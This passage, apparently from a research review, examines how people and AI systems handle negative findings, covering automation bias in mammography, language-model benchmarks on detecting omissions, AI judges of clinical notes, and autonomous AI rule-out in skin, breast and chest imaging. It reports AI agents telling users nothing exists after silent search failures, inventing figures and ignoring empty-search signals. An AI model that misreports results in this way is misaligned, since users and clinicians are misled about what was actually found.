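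An overall gain can therefore hide a loss for the women whose cancers the software misses. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists in the Gommers study spent more time on the areas the software marked and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the marks are right, but a tumour the software has missed is in the part that now gets less attention. A study has to report the software's misses separately, as the Nottingham team did, to show whether this matters.

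Marks do not always narrow the search. In a small study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers took longer when the software's boxes were on the screen. How marks affect the search probably depends on the display and the task.

Relying on AI might also weaken the skill people need to check its findings. Sánchez describes four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, experienced doctors there found precancerous growths in 28.4% of cases in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

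### What might keep people looking

The best-supported remedy is for people to make their own judgement before they see the AI's. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory work by Kunar in which people found cancers best when they first viewed the mammogram without the computer's marks, then switched the marks on. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane calls this the cheapest protection available. However, readers who work this way can't use the AI to save time on the first look.

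It also lets readers change their minds afterwards. In the Swedish study, the more experienced reader switched 102 mammograms from suspicious without AI to normal with it, and made the opposite change for only four. Of the 102 women, 32 had cancer.

A stricter rule would let the AI add findings but never cancel one that a person has already recorded. Applied to the Swedish readings, it would have kept the 307 cancers found without AI and added the 16 found only with it, for a total of 323 of 379, or 85%. Readers found 75% when the AI's output could also lead them to drop a finding. The stricter rule would also have raised the number of false recalls among the 379 healthy women from 53 to at least 124.

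Withholding "normal" labels, as in Patterson and Kunar's first two experiments, has almost no downside. The evidence for doing so comes from untrained people, but Patterson and Kunar are probably right that a radiologist would search more thoroughly without an explicit "Cancer Absent" label. This only partly solves the problem, because people learn that no label means "normal". A neutral message such as "analysis finished" would at least show that the software had not crashed, without giving any information about the patient.

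Training has a weaker record. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The course did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so nobody can tell whether it helped. Patterson and Kunar's participants had practised with feedback and knew that some messages would be wrong, but they still relied on the messages too much.

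Specific information may help more than general warnings. Patterson and Kunar cite an experiment in which people searched more thoroughly after hearing that the computer was less accurate. Sossavi and colleagues found that telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a colleague raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. With a negative report, it would help to tell readers which kinds of cancer the software tends to miss.

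Planted test cases, like the weapon images that airports add to X-rays of bags, could give people experience of misses that they don't get from everyday work. To counter reliance on an AI, the planted cases would have to be ones where the AI reports nothing, and the reader would have to learn the answer soon afterwards. The evidence for this approach is indirect. People check a system more after seeing it fail, and they find more cancers when cancers are common. However, the Swedish readers found more cancers in a list where half the women had one, and they also raised many more false alarms. A hospital could never plant cases at that rate, and whether one in a hundred would be enough is unknown.

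A hospital can also lower the software's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers. The Nottingham team recommends this, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. But median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, and people who see too many false marks start to ignore the true ones. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked.

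## Can language models tell "not found" from "not there"?

AI agents now run searches and tell users what the results mean, so they too have to interpret empty results. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial directory for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The search term "vice_president" returned nobody, while "vp", the term the directory uses, returned 28,417 people. The first search produced no error message, so an agent that ran it could easily report that no such people exist.

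To tell "not found" from "not there", a model has to judge whether a search was complete enough to justify "no". A different ability is noticing that something is missing from a text, such as a line from a poem or an allergy from a medical note. Researchers have mostly tested the two separately.

### Spotting a missing line

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens, or a few thousand words. A simple program that compares the two versions line by line could solve the task.

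The team scored 14 models by F1, a measure that reaches 100% only if a model names every missing line and no others. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71%, and GPT-4o averaged 42%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding lines from *Harry Potter* that the team had inserted. On the poems, all three scored about 99%, compared with 74%, 33% and 30% when identifying missing lines. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a line of *Harry Potter* stands out in an old poem even to someone who has never seen the original.

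Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models weigh each part of their input as they produce the next word. A deleted line leaves nothing for attention to pick out. To test this, the team put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1-mini. The result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause of the difficulty.

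Models generally did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for anyone looking for a single gap. This may be partly because a few wrongly named lines lower the score more when there are few correct ones to name.

All 14 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and an agent that can run code could now do the comparison with a program. But later models have also struggled to notice omissions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave GPT-5.1 a simple rule, 15 words and a proposed list of the words that satisfied the rule, and asked it to correct the list. Its success rate was 94% at catching wrong words the team had added and 64% at restoring correct words the team had removed.

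However, GPT-5.1 also tried to remove words from 64% of the lists that were already correct, and to add words to 54% of them. Its detection rate was 30 percentage points above its false alarm rate for wrong words, but only 9 points above it for missing words, a difference small enough to be chance. The comparison for missing words is harsh, since adding any word to a correct list is easier than naming the one that is missing, but a reviewer that tries to change more than half of all correct lists is still not much use.

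### AI judges of clinical notes

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of these notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The usual automatic check is an AI judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems. A program cannot check the note line by line because there is no complete version to compare it with.

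To find out whether judges notice omissions, the team made 500 pairs of notes, each a complete note and a copy with one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. Removing a fact was hard because medical notes repeat information. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the team's checks.

The team measured how often a judge rated the flawed note lower than the complete version, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance level. Eight versions of a judge based on a GPT model scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

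Four of those eight judges had instructions only to check that the transcript supported the note's contents, so their failure to detect omissions is unsurprising. The other four also had instructions to look for missing information but still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

In practice, a judge is given one note, with no counterpart to compare it with. The judge version that had scored 0.63 flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. The likelihood ratio of a pass from this judge is about 0.98, so a hospital would learn almost nothing from a pass about whether a note had an omission.

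Neither rewording the prompt nor combining eight answers produced a usable detector. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. One version caught about 20% of flawed notes while flagging 1% to 4% of complete ones. But in the paired test, it too was much better at detecting added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96 in two versions) than omissions (0.55 and 0.68).

People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, about the same share as they caught of other planted errors. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

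### Turning one absence question into many presence checks

The question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues replaced it with a series of questions that do:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so gaps in the note cannot influence the list.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades how serious it would be to leave out each of the rest.
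3. For each remaining fact, a model answers whether the note records it, and the system double-checks any fact that seems to be absent.
4. The system flags the note if a fact graded critical is absent.

For example, if a patient mentions an allergy to clindamycin, one question in step 3 is whether the note records it. A model can answer this by looking for the allergy in the note.

An automatic prompt optimiser produced much the same procedure. Its winning prompt instructs a single judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one. This worked once the team gave the judge enough room to reason. The judge scores each note out of 10, and the system flags anything below 10.

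| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag tells the reader | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Both methods are far better than the ordinary judges, but a pass from either is still weak evidence that a note has no omissions. If 30% of notes have an omission, a note that passes the single prompt still has about a 22% chance of having one. The separate steps catch fewer flawed notes, but a doctor can act on their flags more quickly because each flag names what to look for.

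Most of the improvement seems to come from asking about each fact separately. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result in the paired test rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate answer for each fact, the result was 0.79. How the system combines those answers also matters, because one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes an average. At the same false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of flawed notes, while the rule in step 4 caught 20.6%.

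*Judging Is Not Enumerating* found a similar effect in a simpler task, listing all the words that satisfy a stated rule. Turning on reasoning, which lets a model test the words one at a time, raised GPT-5.1's F1 score from 67% to 98% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 88% to 96%. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 26% when it listed the words itself and 99.9% when it wrote a short program to test each word.

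Among other limits, the list-and-check methods rarely flagged a note when a fact was gone from its main place but still appeared elsewhere. In the 57 pairs of this kind, the separate steps flagged no notes and the single prompt flagged four. The remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a doctor in a hurry might not look, though one could argue that such a note is not really missing anything.

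The separate steps are also poor at catching invented facts, because an invented fact is not on the list and does not remove any fact that is. A hospital would need another judge to catch them.

Performance also changed on real notes. The single prompt was tested on 261 notes from commercial scribes and flagged 85% of those with a known omission, but also 44% of those with no known error. Some of the notes with no known error probably had omissions that nobody had found, so the actual false alarm rate may be lower. With a new threshold chosen on these notes, the prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a known omission and 5% of those with no known error.

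Finally, the list itself can have gaps, and nobody checks the note for a fact that the list leaves out. This was a minor problem here. In a test on invented consultations, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down for those consultations, excluding a few lists that failed a quality check. But a transcript is short and contains every fact the list needs. Someone auditing a large codebase has no document that lists everything that could be wrong with it.

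### When is the evidence complete enough for "no"?

A model can correctly read every line it receives and still draw the wrong conclusion from what is missing. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called CROWN-QA to measure this. The thing asked about never appears in the evidence, and the model has to decide whether the answer is "no" or "unknown".

The correct answer is "no" only if the evidence is complete for some scope and that scope includes everything the question asks about. This coverage condition applies to any negative report, and here the model has to work out from ordinary language whether the evidence meets it.

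In one question, the model must say whether an invented conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. It is given three titles, none of which contains the phrase. In one version, the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the correct answer is "no". In the other, they come from a "highlights digest", which may have left papers out, so the correct answer is "unknown".

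Evidence can also be complete but cover too little. If the question is whether a paper appeared anywhere at a conference, a complete index of the main track does not justify answering "no", because the paper might be in another track.

Min and colleagues use *over-closure* for answering "no" when the answer should be "unknown", and *under-closure* for answering "unknown" when it should be "no". A model that always says "unknown" never over-closes, but it is useless to someone who has a complete list and wants to know whether a name is on it. The main part of the test therefore uses 2,500 pairs of cases that have the same question and listed facts and differ only in coverage.

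The team tested three fairly small models with several prompts. Each cell in the table shows the over-closure rate, followed by the under-closure rate.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| States the rule | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| States the rule and says to answer "unknown" if uncertain | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
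| States the rule and asks for a second check | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| States the rule and asks for step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |

With the plain prompt, all three models were more likely to give an unjustified "no" than an unnecessary "unknown". Gemma answered "no" in three quarters of the cases where the correct answer was "unknown".

Changing the prompt mostly reduced one error while increasing the other, as moving a detector's threshold does. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if uncertain halved its over-closure rate compared with giving it the rule alone, but more than doubled its under-closure rate. Asking for a second check made Qwen more cautious and Gemma less cautious.

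Compared with the plain prompt, combining step-by-step reasoning with the rule reduced both errors for Qwen and Haiku. It also cut Gemma's over-closure rate by about two thirds, though Gemma gave a few more unnecessary "unknowns".

Even then, the models had trouble when they had to infer coverage from the type of source. With the rule and reasoning, Haiku was right about both members of every pair that stated whether the list was complete. When the only clue was a phrase such as "highlights digest", it correctly answered "unknown" for only 22% of the partial sources. Some of these cases are debatable, since the team set the correct answers itself rather than surveying readers. A person might take an "update bulletin" to be complete, though it is harder to defend reading a "highlights digest" that way.

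The team also used real documents. One question was whether the warnings section of a label for the drug atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees either the whole section, which justifies "no", or only the subsection on blood pressure, which does not. With the plain prompt, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" for only 41% of such subsections, but with the rule and reasoning it did so for all of them. But on real conference proceedings, with the same rule and reasoning, it answered "unknown" for only 28% of incomplete selections of titles.

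### Searches that hide their failures

In CROWN-QA, the evidence comes with a description of its source, but an agent doing its own search often has less information. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, sets tasks such as finding every clinical trial of mRNA vaccines that began in 2024, and the agent gets no signal when it has found them all.

Li and colleagues ran 12 models as agents on live commercial databases, including some that can misread a query without reporting an error. When a database misread a query, the models noticed in 12% of cases and never repaired the search. In 41% of cases they told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% they made up a figure.

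A small change to the databases' technical descriptions prevented the problem. The models used a wrong search term in all 88 attempts when a description gave only examples of the accepted terms, but in none of 89 when it listed every accepted term in a form that software could check. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the databases, but the remedy does not depend on that platform.

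A tool can also return part of the answer without indicating that the rest is missing. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of a database that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which an agent then describes as "the records". A user who asks whether a certain protein is in the database could get a "no" based on a tenth of the records. In the paper's audit of 15 scientific tools, the agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that results might be cut short. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise found that nearly all the variation in its results depended on whether the tool signalled its failure.

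This suggests that search tools should report when they find nothing useful, but not every model responds to such a message. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the answers to 557 questions from a searchable collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. An ordinary search tool would still return its closest matches, however irrelevant. They had the tool reply instead that it had found no reliable results and that the information might not be in the collection.

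| Model | Answered "unknown" with ordinary search | Answered "unknown" when the tool reported finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | 23% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1% | 3% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the strongest models in the experiment, mostly ignored the message and answered from memory. That is not always a mistake, since the questions had real answers and these two models got 39% of them right without any supporting passage. But someone who wants to know what is in a particular collection needs to hear that the search found nothing, even if the model can answer from memory. Telling these two models in the system prompt to answer "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence worked better than the message, but raised the share of "unknown" answers only to 17%.

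This experiment measured how readily the models answered "unknown", so it does not show how often Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 would wrongly say "no". CROWN-QA measures that error, but only in three smaller models, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Reasoning helped in several of the experiments, so newer models may well make fewer unjustified claims of absence. But Haiku 4.5 took the empty search into account far more often than Opus 5.5 did, so greater general ability is not enough reason to expect that improvement.

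## Can an AI's negative finding replace a clinician's check?

Some health services already end an examination when an AI finds nothing, and researchers have begun to count the patients for whom the AI was wrong. The risk depends largely on who looks at a case after the AI's negative finding.

Some software only changes the order in which radiologists read scans, putting the ones it flags as urgent first. If it misses a bleed in someone's brain, that person waits longer, which can be dangerous, but a radiologist eventually reads the scan. When software is used to rule out disease, nobody reads the scans it marks as negative, so a missed bleed goes unnoticed until the patient gets worse or someone examines them for another reason.

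Arrangements differ in how much checking they leave to clinicians. A screening programme that normally has two radiologists read every mammogram can assign just one to those the AI scores as low-risk. Alternatively, both radiologists can keep reading every mammogram, with a label on those the AI classifies as normal. Health chatbots leave the least checking to clinicians, because no clinician sees the case unless the user consults one.

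### Discharge without a dermatologist

DERM, a program from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of moles and other skin lesions. A member of staff takes the picture with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, if DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway, with advice to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it changes. If DERM flags the lesion as suspected cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case.

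In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on new treatments and devices, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. Its draft had recommended only further research, but a panel that considered objections found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early decisions. Dermatology departments badly need help. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, they receive 1.2 million referrals a year in the UK. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer.

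In the company's data from NHS services, DERM's sensitivity was 97% for skin cancer and 95% for melanoma. The data covered 85,955 lesions from April 2020 to November 2023, but only 27,747 could be used to calculate sensitivity. The rest were assessed by an older version of DERM, came from outside hospital services, or had no usable final outcome. Excluding lesions without a final outcome can introduce verification bias, because lesions that DERM clears are less likely to get a final diagnosis than those it flags.

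10,000 urgent referrals would include 600 cancers, and DERM would miss 18 of them if the 97% sensitivity is right. At the 42% specificity assumed in the company's economic model, DERM would also correctly clear 3,948 harmless lesions. About one in 220 of the cleared patients would have cancer, compared with one in 17 of all those referred. This fourteenfold reduction in the odds of cancer is much stronger evidence than the collapsed-lung program in Alicante provided.

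Patients also need to know whether a dermatologist would have done better, but there is less evidence on this. In one study, DERM's sensitivity was 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patient in person. In another, it was 94.0%, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists working from photographs. Neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. Because the confidence intervals overlapped, the committee agreed that there was "no evidence to suggest that DERM is less sensitive". Later, the same document lists as a potential benefit that DERM "would not miss more cancers" than a dermatologist.

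Finding no significant difference between DERM and dermatologists does not show that they are equivalent. Altman and Bland described the same mistaken inference in clinical trials. The second study is compatible with DERM missing between 2% and 15% of cancers, and with dermatologists missing between 0.5% and 11%. An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance could support a claim of equivalence, but the study would need to include more cancers.

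Results since then have favoured DERM. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers DERM's first three months at a hospital in North West England, where its sensitivity was 95.3% and the dermatologists' was 88.5%. Both were measured mainly against laboratory examination of tissue, so a missed cancer in a lesion that nobody removed would not lower either figure.

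The company's own monitoring figures are even better. For December 2023 to November 2025, Skin Analytics reports a sensitivity of 98% across 9,742 skin cancers and 97% across 1,889 melanomas, which means about 57 melanomas were missed. It also reports a negative predictive value of 99.9% for melanoma, but that figure is high largely because melanoma is rare among referrals. Melanomas were about a fifth of the cancers, so if 6% of referrals are cancers, about 98.8% of referrals are free of melanoma before the AI assesses them.

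### What a second reader adds

Before hospitals let DERM discharge patients without human review, dermatologists checked its decisions. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, a consultant working with Skin Analytics used the patient's clinical information and smartphone photographs to review every case that DERM had marked for discharge. NICE reports that these second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the proposed discharges.

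Overturning a discharge meant only that a hospital dermatologist would look at the case, not that DERM had missed a cancer. DERM's sensitivity in that study was between 96% and 100%, and its specificity was a little over 70%. In 10,000 referrals with 600 cancers, it would therefore clear about 6,800 lesions, including at most 24 cancers. If the second readers overturned 45% of those discharges, or about 3,100, more than 99% of those patients would not have cancer. Some may have had another condition that needed treatment, and some readers may have been cautious because they lacked the digital-camera images that hospital dermatologists could use.

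The second read probably catches some cancers. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95%, a professional's review would raise it to about 98%. In the same 10,000 referrals, that would mean finding 18 more cancers, with about 170 extra hospital reviews for each. Whether the second read is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed skin cancer is compared with a needless review. It also takes up much of the dermatologists' time that DERM was supposed to free.

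### What DERM's "benign" leaves out

About a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway are outside DERM's scope, including those under hair, on the palms or soles, or involving a nail. These go to a person. An AI that declines cases it cannot assess is safer than one that clears them, because everyone can see which cases it did not assess.

DERM can recognise only six types of benign lesion and two types of pre-cancer, so a patient who leaves the urgent pathway may still have an untreated skin disease. It also examines only the lesions that someone photographs. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person can check the whole body and may find a cancer that the referral did not mention, although NICE's experts said that dermatologists currently have too little time for this.

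There is very little evidence on how well DERM works for people with black or brown skin. One of the two comparison studies included no one with black skin, and in the other, 1% of participants had black skin. The company's more recent data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, which NICE's assessors took as a sign that DERM works equally well for them. But fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian groups. If 6% of the 27,747 usable lesions were cancers, only about eight would be in these patients, and finding all eight would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 31%. People from these groups are also more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM does not assess.

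Sending these patients to a clinician has drawbacks too. According to the company, clinicians are less accurate on darker skin and more often put such patients on routine waiting lists, where they may wait up to 12 months.

NHS England recommends that a professional review DERM's results for people with black or brown skin throughout the three years. For everyone else, a hospital should consider second reads when it introduces DERM and can move to autonomous use once its staff are confident in how they use it. Patients must give informed consent. NICE also wants regular monitoring of accuracy, national oversight, and a way back into care for discharged patients whose lesions change. The way back into care matters most for a patient whom DERM has wrongly cleared, but it works only if the patient keeps checking the lesion after being told it is benign.

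### A million Norwegian mammograms

The numbers are much larger in breast screening. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran an AI system from the German company Vara on the images from 1,017,208 examinations in Norway's national screening programme between 2004 and 2021. Two radiologists had read each examination at the time. The team knew which women were diagnosed with cancer at screening (5,977) and which were diagnosed afterwards (1,812), mostly within two years of a negative result. Cancers diagnosed afterwards are called interval cancers.

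The team then asked how many of these cancers the program would have missed if it had called a fixed share of examinations negative, starting with the lowest scores.

| Share called negative | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) |

At 70%, the program would have missed 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists found and 34.5% of the cancers that screening did not find. The first group includes the cancers that are easiest to see.

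Not all of those are reading errors. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in a Swiss programme re-examined the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw no abnormality in 82. Some of those tumours probably did not exist yet. Still, the Norwegian program detected signs of many interval cancers. It ranked 34.5% of them in its lowest 70%, where a random ranking would have put 70%.

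Hovda and colleagues estimate that if no radiologist had read the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations, the sensitivity of the whole programme would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%. The programme would have lost 107 cancers that screening had detected. The interval cancers in that group would not have added to the loss, since screening had missed them anyway. Radiologists would have had about 712,000 fewer examinations to read, and they could have made up for the 107 lost cancers by finding 9% of the interval cancers in the remaining 30% of examinations.

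However, not all of the lost cancers were borderline. In 12 of the 107 cases, a program would have overruled both radiologists, who had independently rated the images at least moderately suspicious.

A better program might not find more of the interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of another product on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of the interval cancers, almost unchanged from 45.0%. The images may not show the other interval cancers. Such programs may also miss the cancers that radiologists miss, if they learn mainly from those that radiologists have found.

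Hovda and colleagues could pick out exactly the lowest 70% because they already had every score. A working clinic has to set its threshold in advance, and the scores can then shift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to recalibrate the threshold of Google's mammography program when they connected it to 12 UK screening sites.

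### The normal label and the safety net

Vara's software was already in daily use in Germany, in a setup that kept radiologists involved. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites for the PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Vara employs some of the researchers.

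The software tags examinations as "normal" when it rates them clearly unsuspicious, and it tagged 56.7% this way. Radiologists see the tag in their worklist before they read the images. The software also has a "safety net" for the 1.5% of examinations it rates most suspicious. If a radiologist judges one of these to be harmless, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

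With the safety net, radiologists form their own judgement before they see the AI's, but with the normal tag they see its judgement first. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that such labels "may exploit automation bias" to reduce needless recalls.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses that the radiologist would otherwise have missed. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal. Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the control group.

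The team then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The AI group would have missed those 20 cancers, but its detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, rather than 17.6%. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group.

This is a good argument for using rule-out and the safety net together, but a weaker one for rule-out alone. The gain comes from the safety net, an alarm that a programme could use while radiologists still read every examination. The burden of reading everything is easier to judge from the 20 cancers themselves. Radiologists read about 7,700 examinations tagged normal for each cancer they found there. At an average of 39 seconds per reading, with two readers, that is about 170 hours of work per cancer. They also recalled 95 women for each cancer found.

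The 20 cancers may understate what the software missed, because the radiologists who looked for them had seen the tag. In the control group, where neither radiologist reported with the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. Less careful reading could explain the difference, and the radiologists did spend less time on tagged images. But the numbers are small, and radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination, sometimes after seeing the tag, so the two groups of images may have differed from the start. Radiologists also recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group, which less careful reading alone wouldn't explain.

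Neither figure includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to count those.

### Interval cancers in a randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial has now reported such a count. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, one radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that, in an earlier analysis of the trial, this cut the radiologists' reading by 44.3%.

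| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its target because the whole interval is below the limit set in advance, a 20% increase. Interval cancers therefore probably did not increase much with AI, but the trial does not establish that they fell.

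The rise in sensitivity is clearer but harder to interpret. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, while only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings (interval cancers). Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, though finding them earlier could still help. Others might never have harmed the woman. The trial's measure of sensitivity counts them all equally, so interval cancers are the better guide to dangerous misses.

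The MASAI trial is strong evidence that an AI's low score can replace the second radiologist reading a mammogram. It didn't test replacing both radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram.

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba, Spain, tested this in a trial that applied two strategies to the same women: standard double reading, and one in which the AI ruled out low-risk mammograms and radiologists read the others with its help. The second strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the summary on cancer.fr (2026). The recall rate rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read about a third of the examinations.

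As in Germany, the strategy can find more cancers overall and still miss some in the mammograms that no radiologist reads. In this trial, two radiologists also read those mammograms in the standard way, which protected the women. The trial therefore shows what rule-out would have detected, but not what happens to women who are sent home based only on the AI's result.

### Chest X-rays

A chest X-ray is harder to certify as normal than a mammogram is to certify as free of cancer, because a chest X-ray can show dozens of different problems. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of programs that identify normal X-rays on their own. They estimated a combined sensitivity of 97.8% and concluded that such programs are ready for clinical use.

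The individual studies give a less settled picture. These are five of them, with the error rates worked out from the counts in the review:

| Country | Abnormal X-rays missed | Miss rate | X-rays cleared | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,011 of 3,033 | 33% | 1,010,825 | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 749 of 19,632 | 3.8% | 936,252 | 0.08% |
| Netherlands | 18 of 225 | 8.0% | 885 | 2.0% |
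| Singapore | 299 of 12,711 | 2.4% | 5,989 | 5.0% |
| Denmark | 10 of 1,100 | 0.9% | 130 | 7.7% |

The Indian program missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet 99.9% of its all-clears were correct, because only 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal. The Danish program missed fewer than 1%, but one in 13 of its all-clears was wrong, because most of those hospital patients had abnormal X-rays. A hospital that chose the program with the more reliable all-clears would pick the one that misses more abnormal X-rays.

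The Danish program would also have saved little work. It cleared 130 of 1,529 X-rays, leaving radiologists to read the other 91%.

Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and only one large study ran under everyday conditions. That study covered 575,549 X-rays in Russia and apparently has the same first author as the review. The review reports that the program had a sensitivity of 99.9% and no false alarms. The study's counts imply that 45% of a general screening population had abnormal X-rays, although elsewhere the review gives a range of 1% to 20%. The most likely explanation is that every X-ray the program flagged was counted as abnormal, which would inflate the sensitivity. This would not affect the count of 290 misses among the 315,491 X-rays the program cleared. If only 1% of all the X-rays were abnormal, the program would have missed about 5% of the abnormal ones.

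Many of the missed abnormalities may also have been harmless, like most of those in the ChestLink study. Until studies agree on which abnormalities matter, a hospital can learn little from one combined sensitivity about whether it can stop reading normal X-rays. A prospective test at that hospital would be more useful, with radiologists still reading at least a random sample of the X-rays the program clears.

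### Chatbots that send emergencies home

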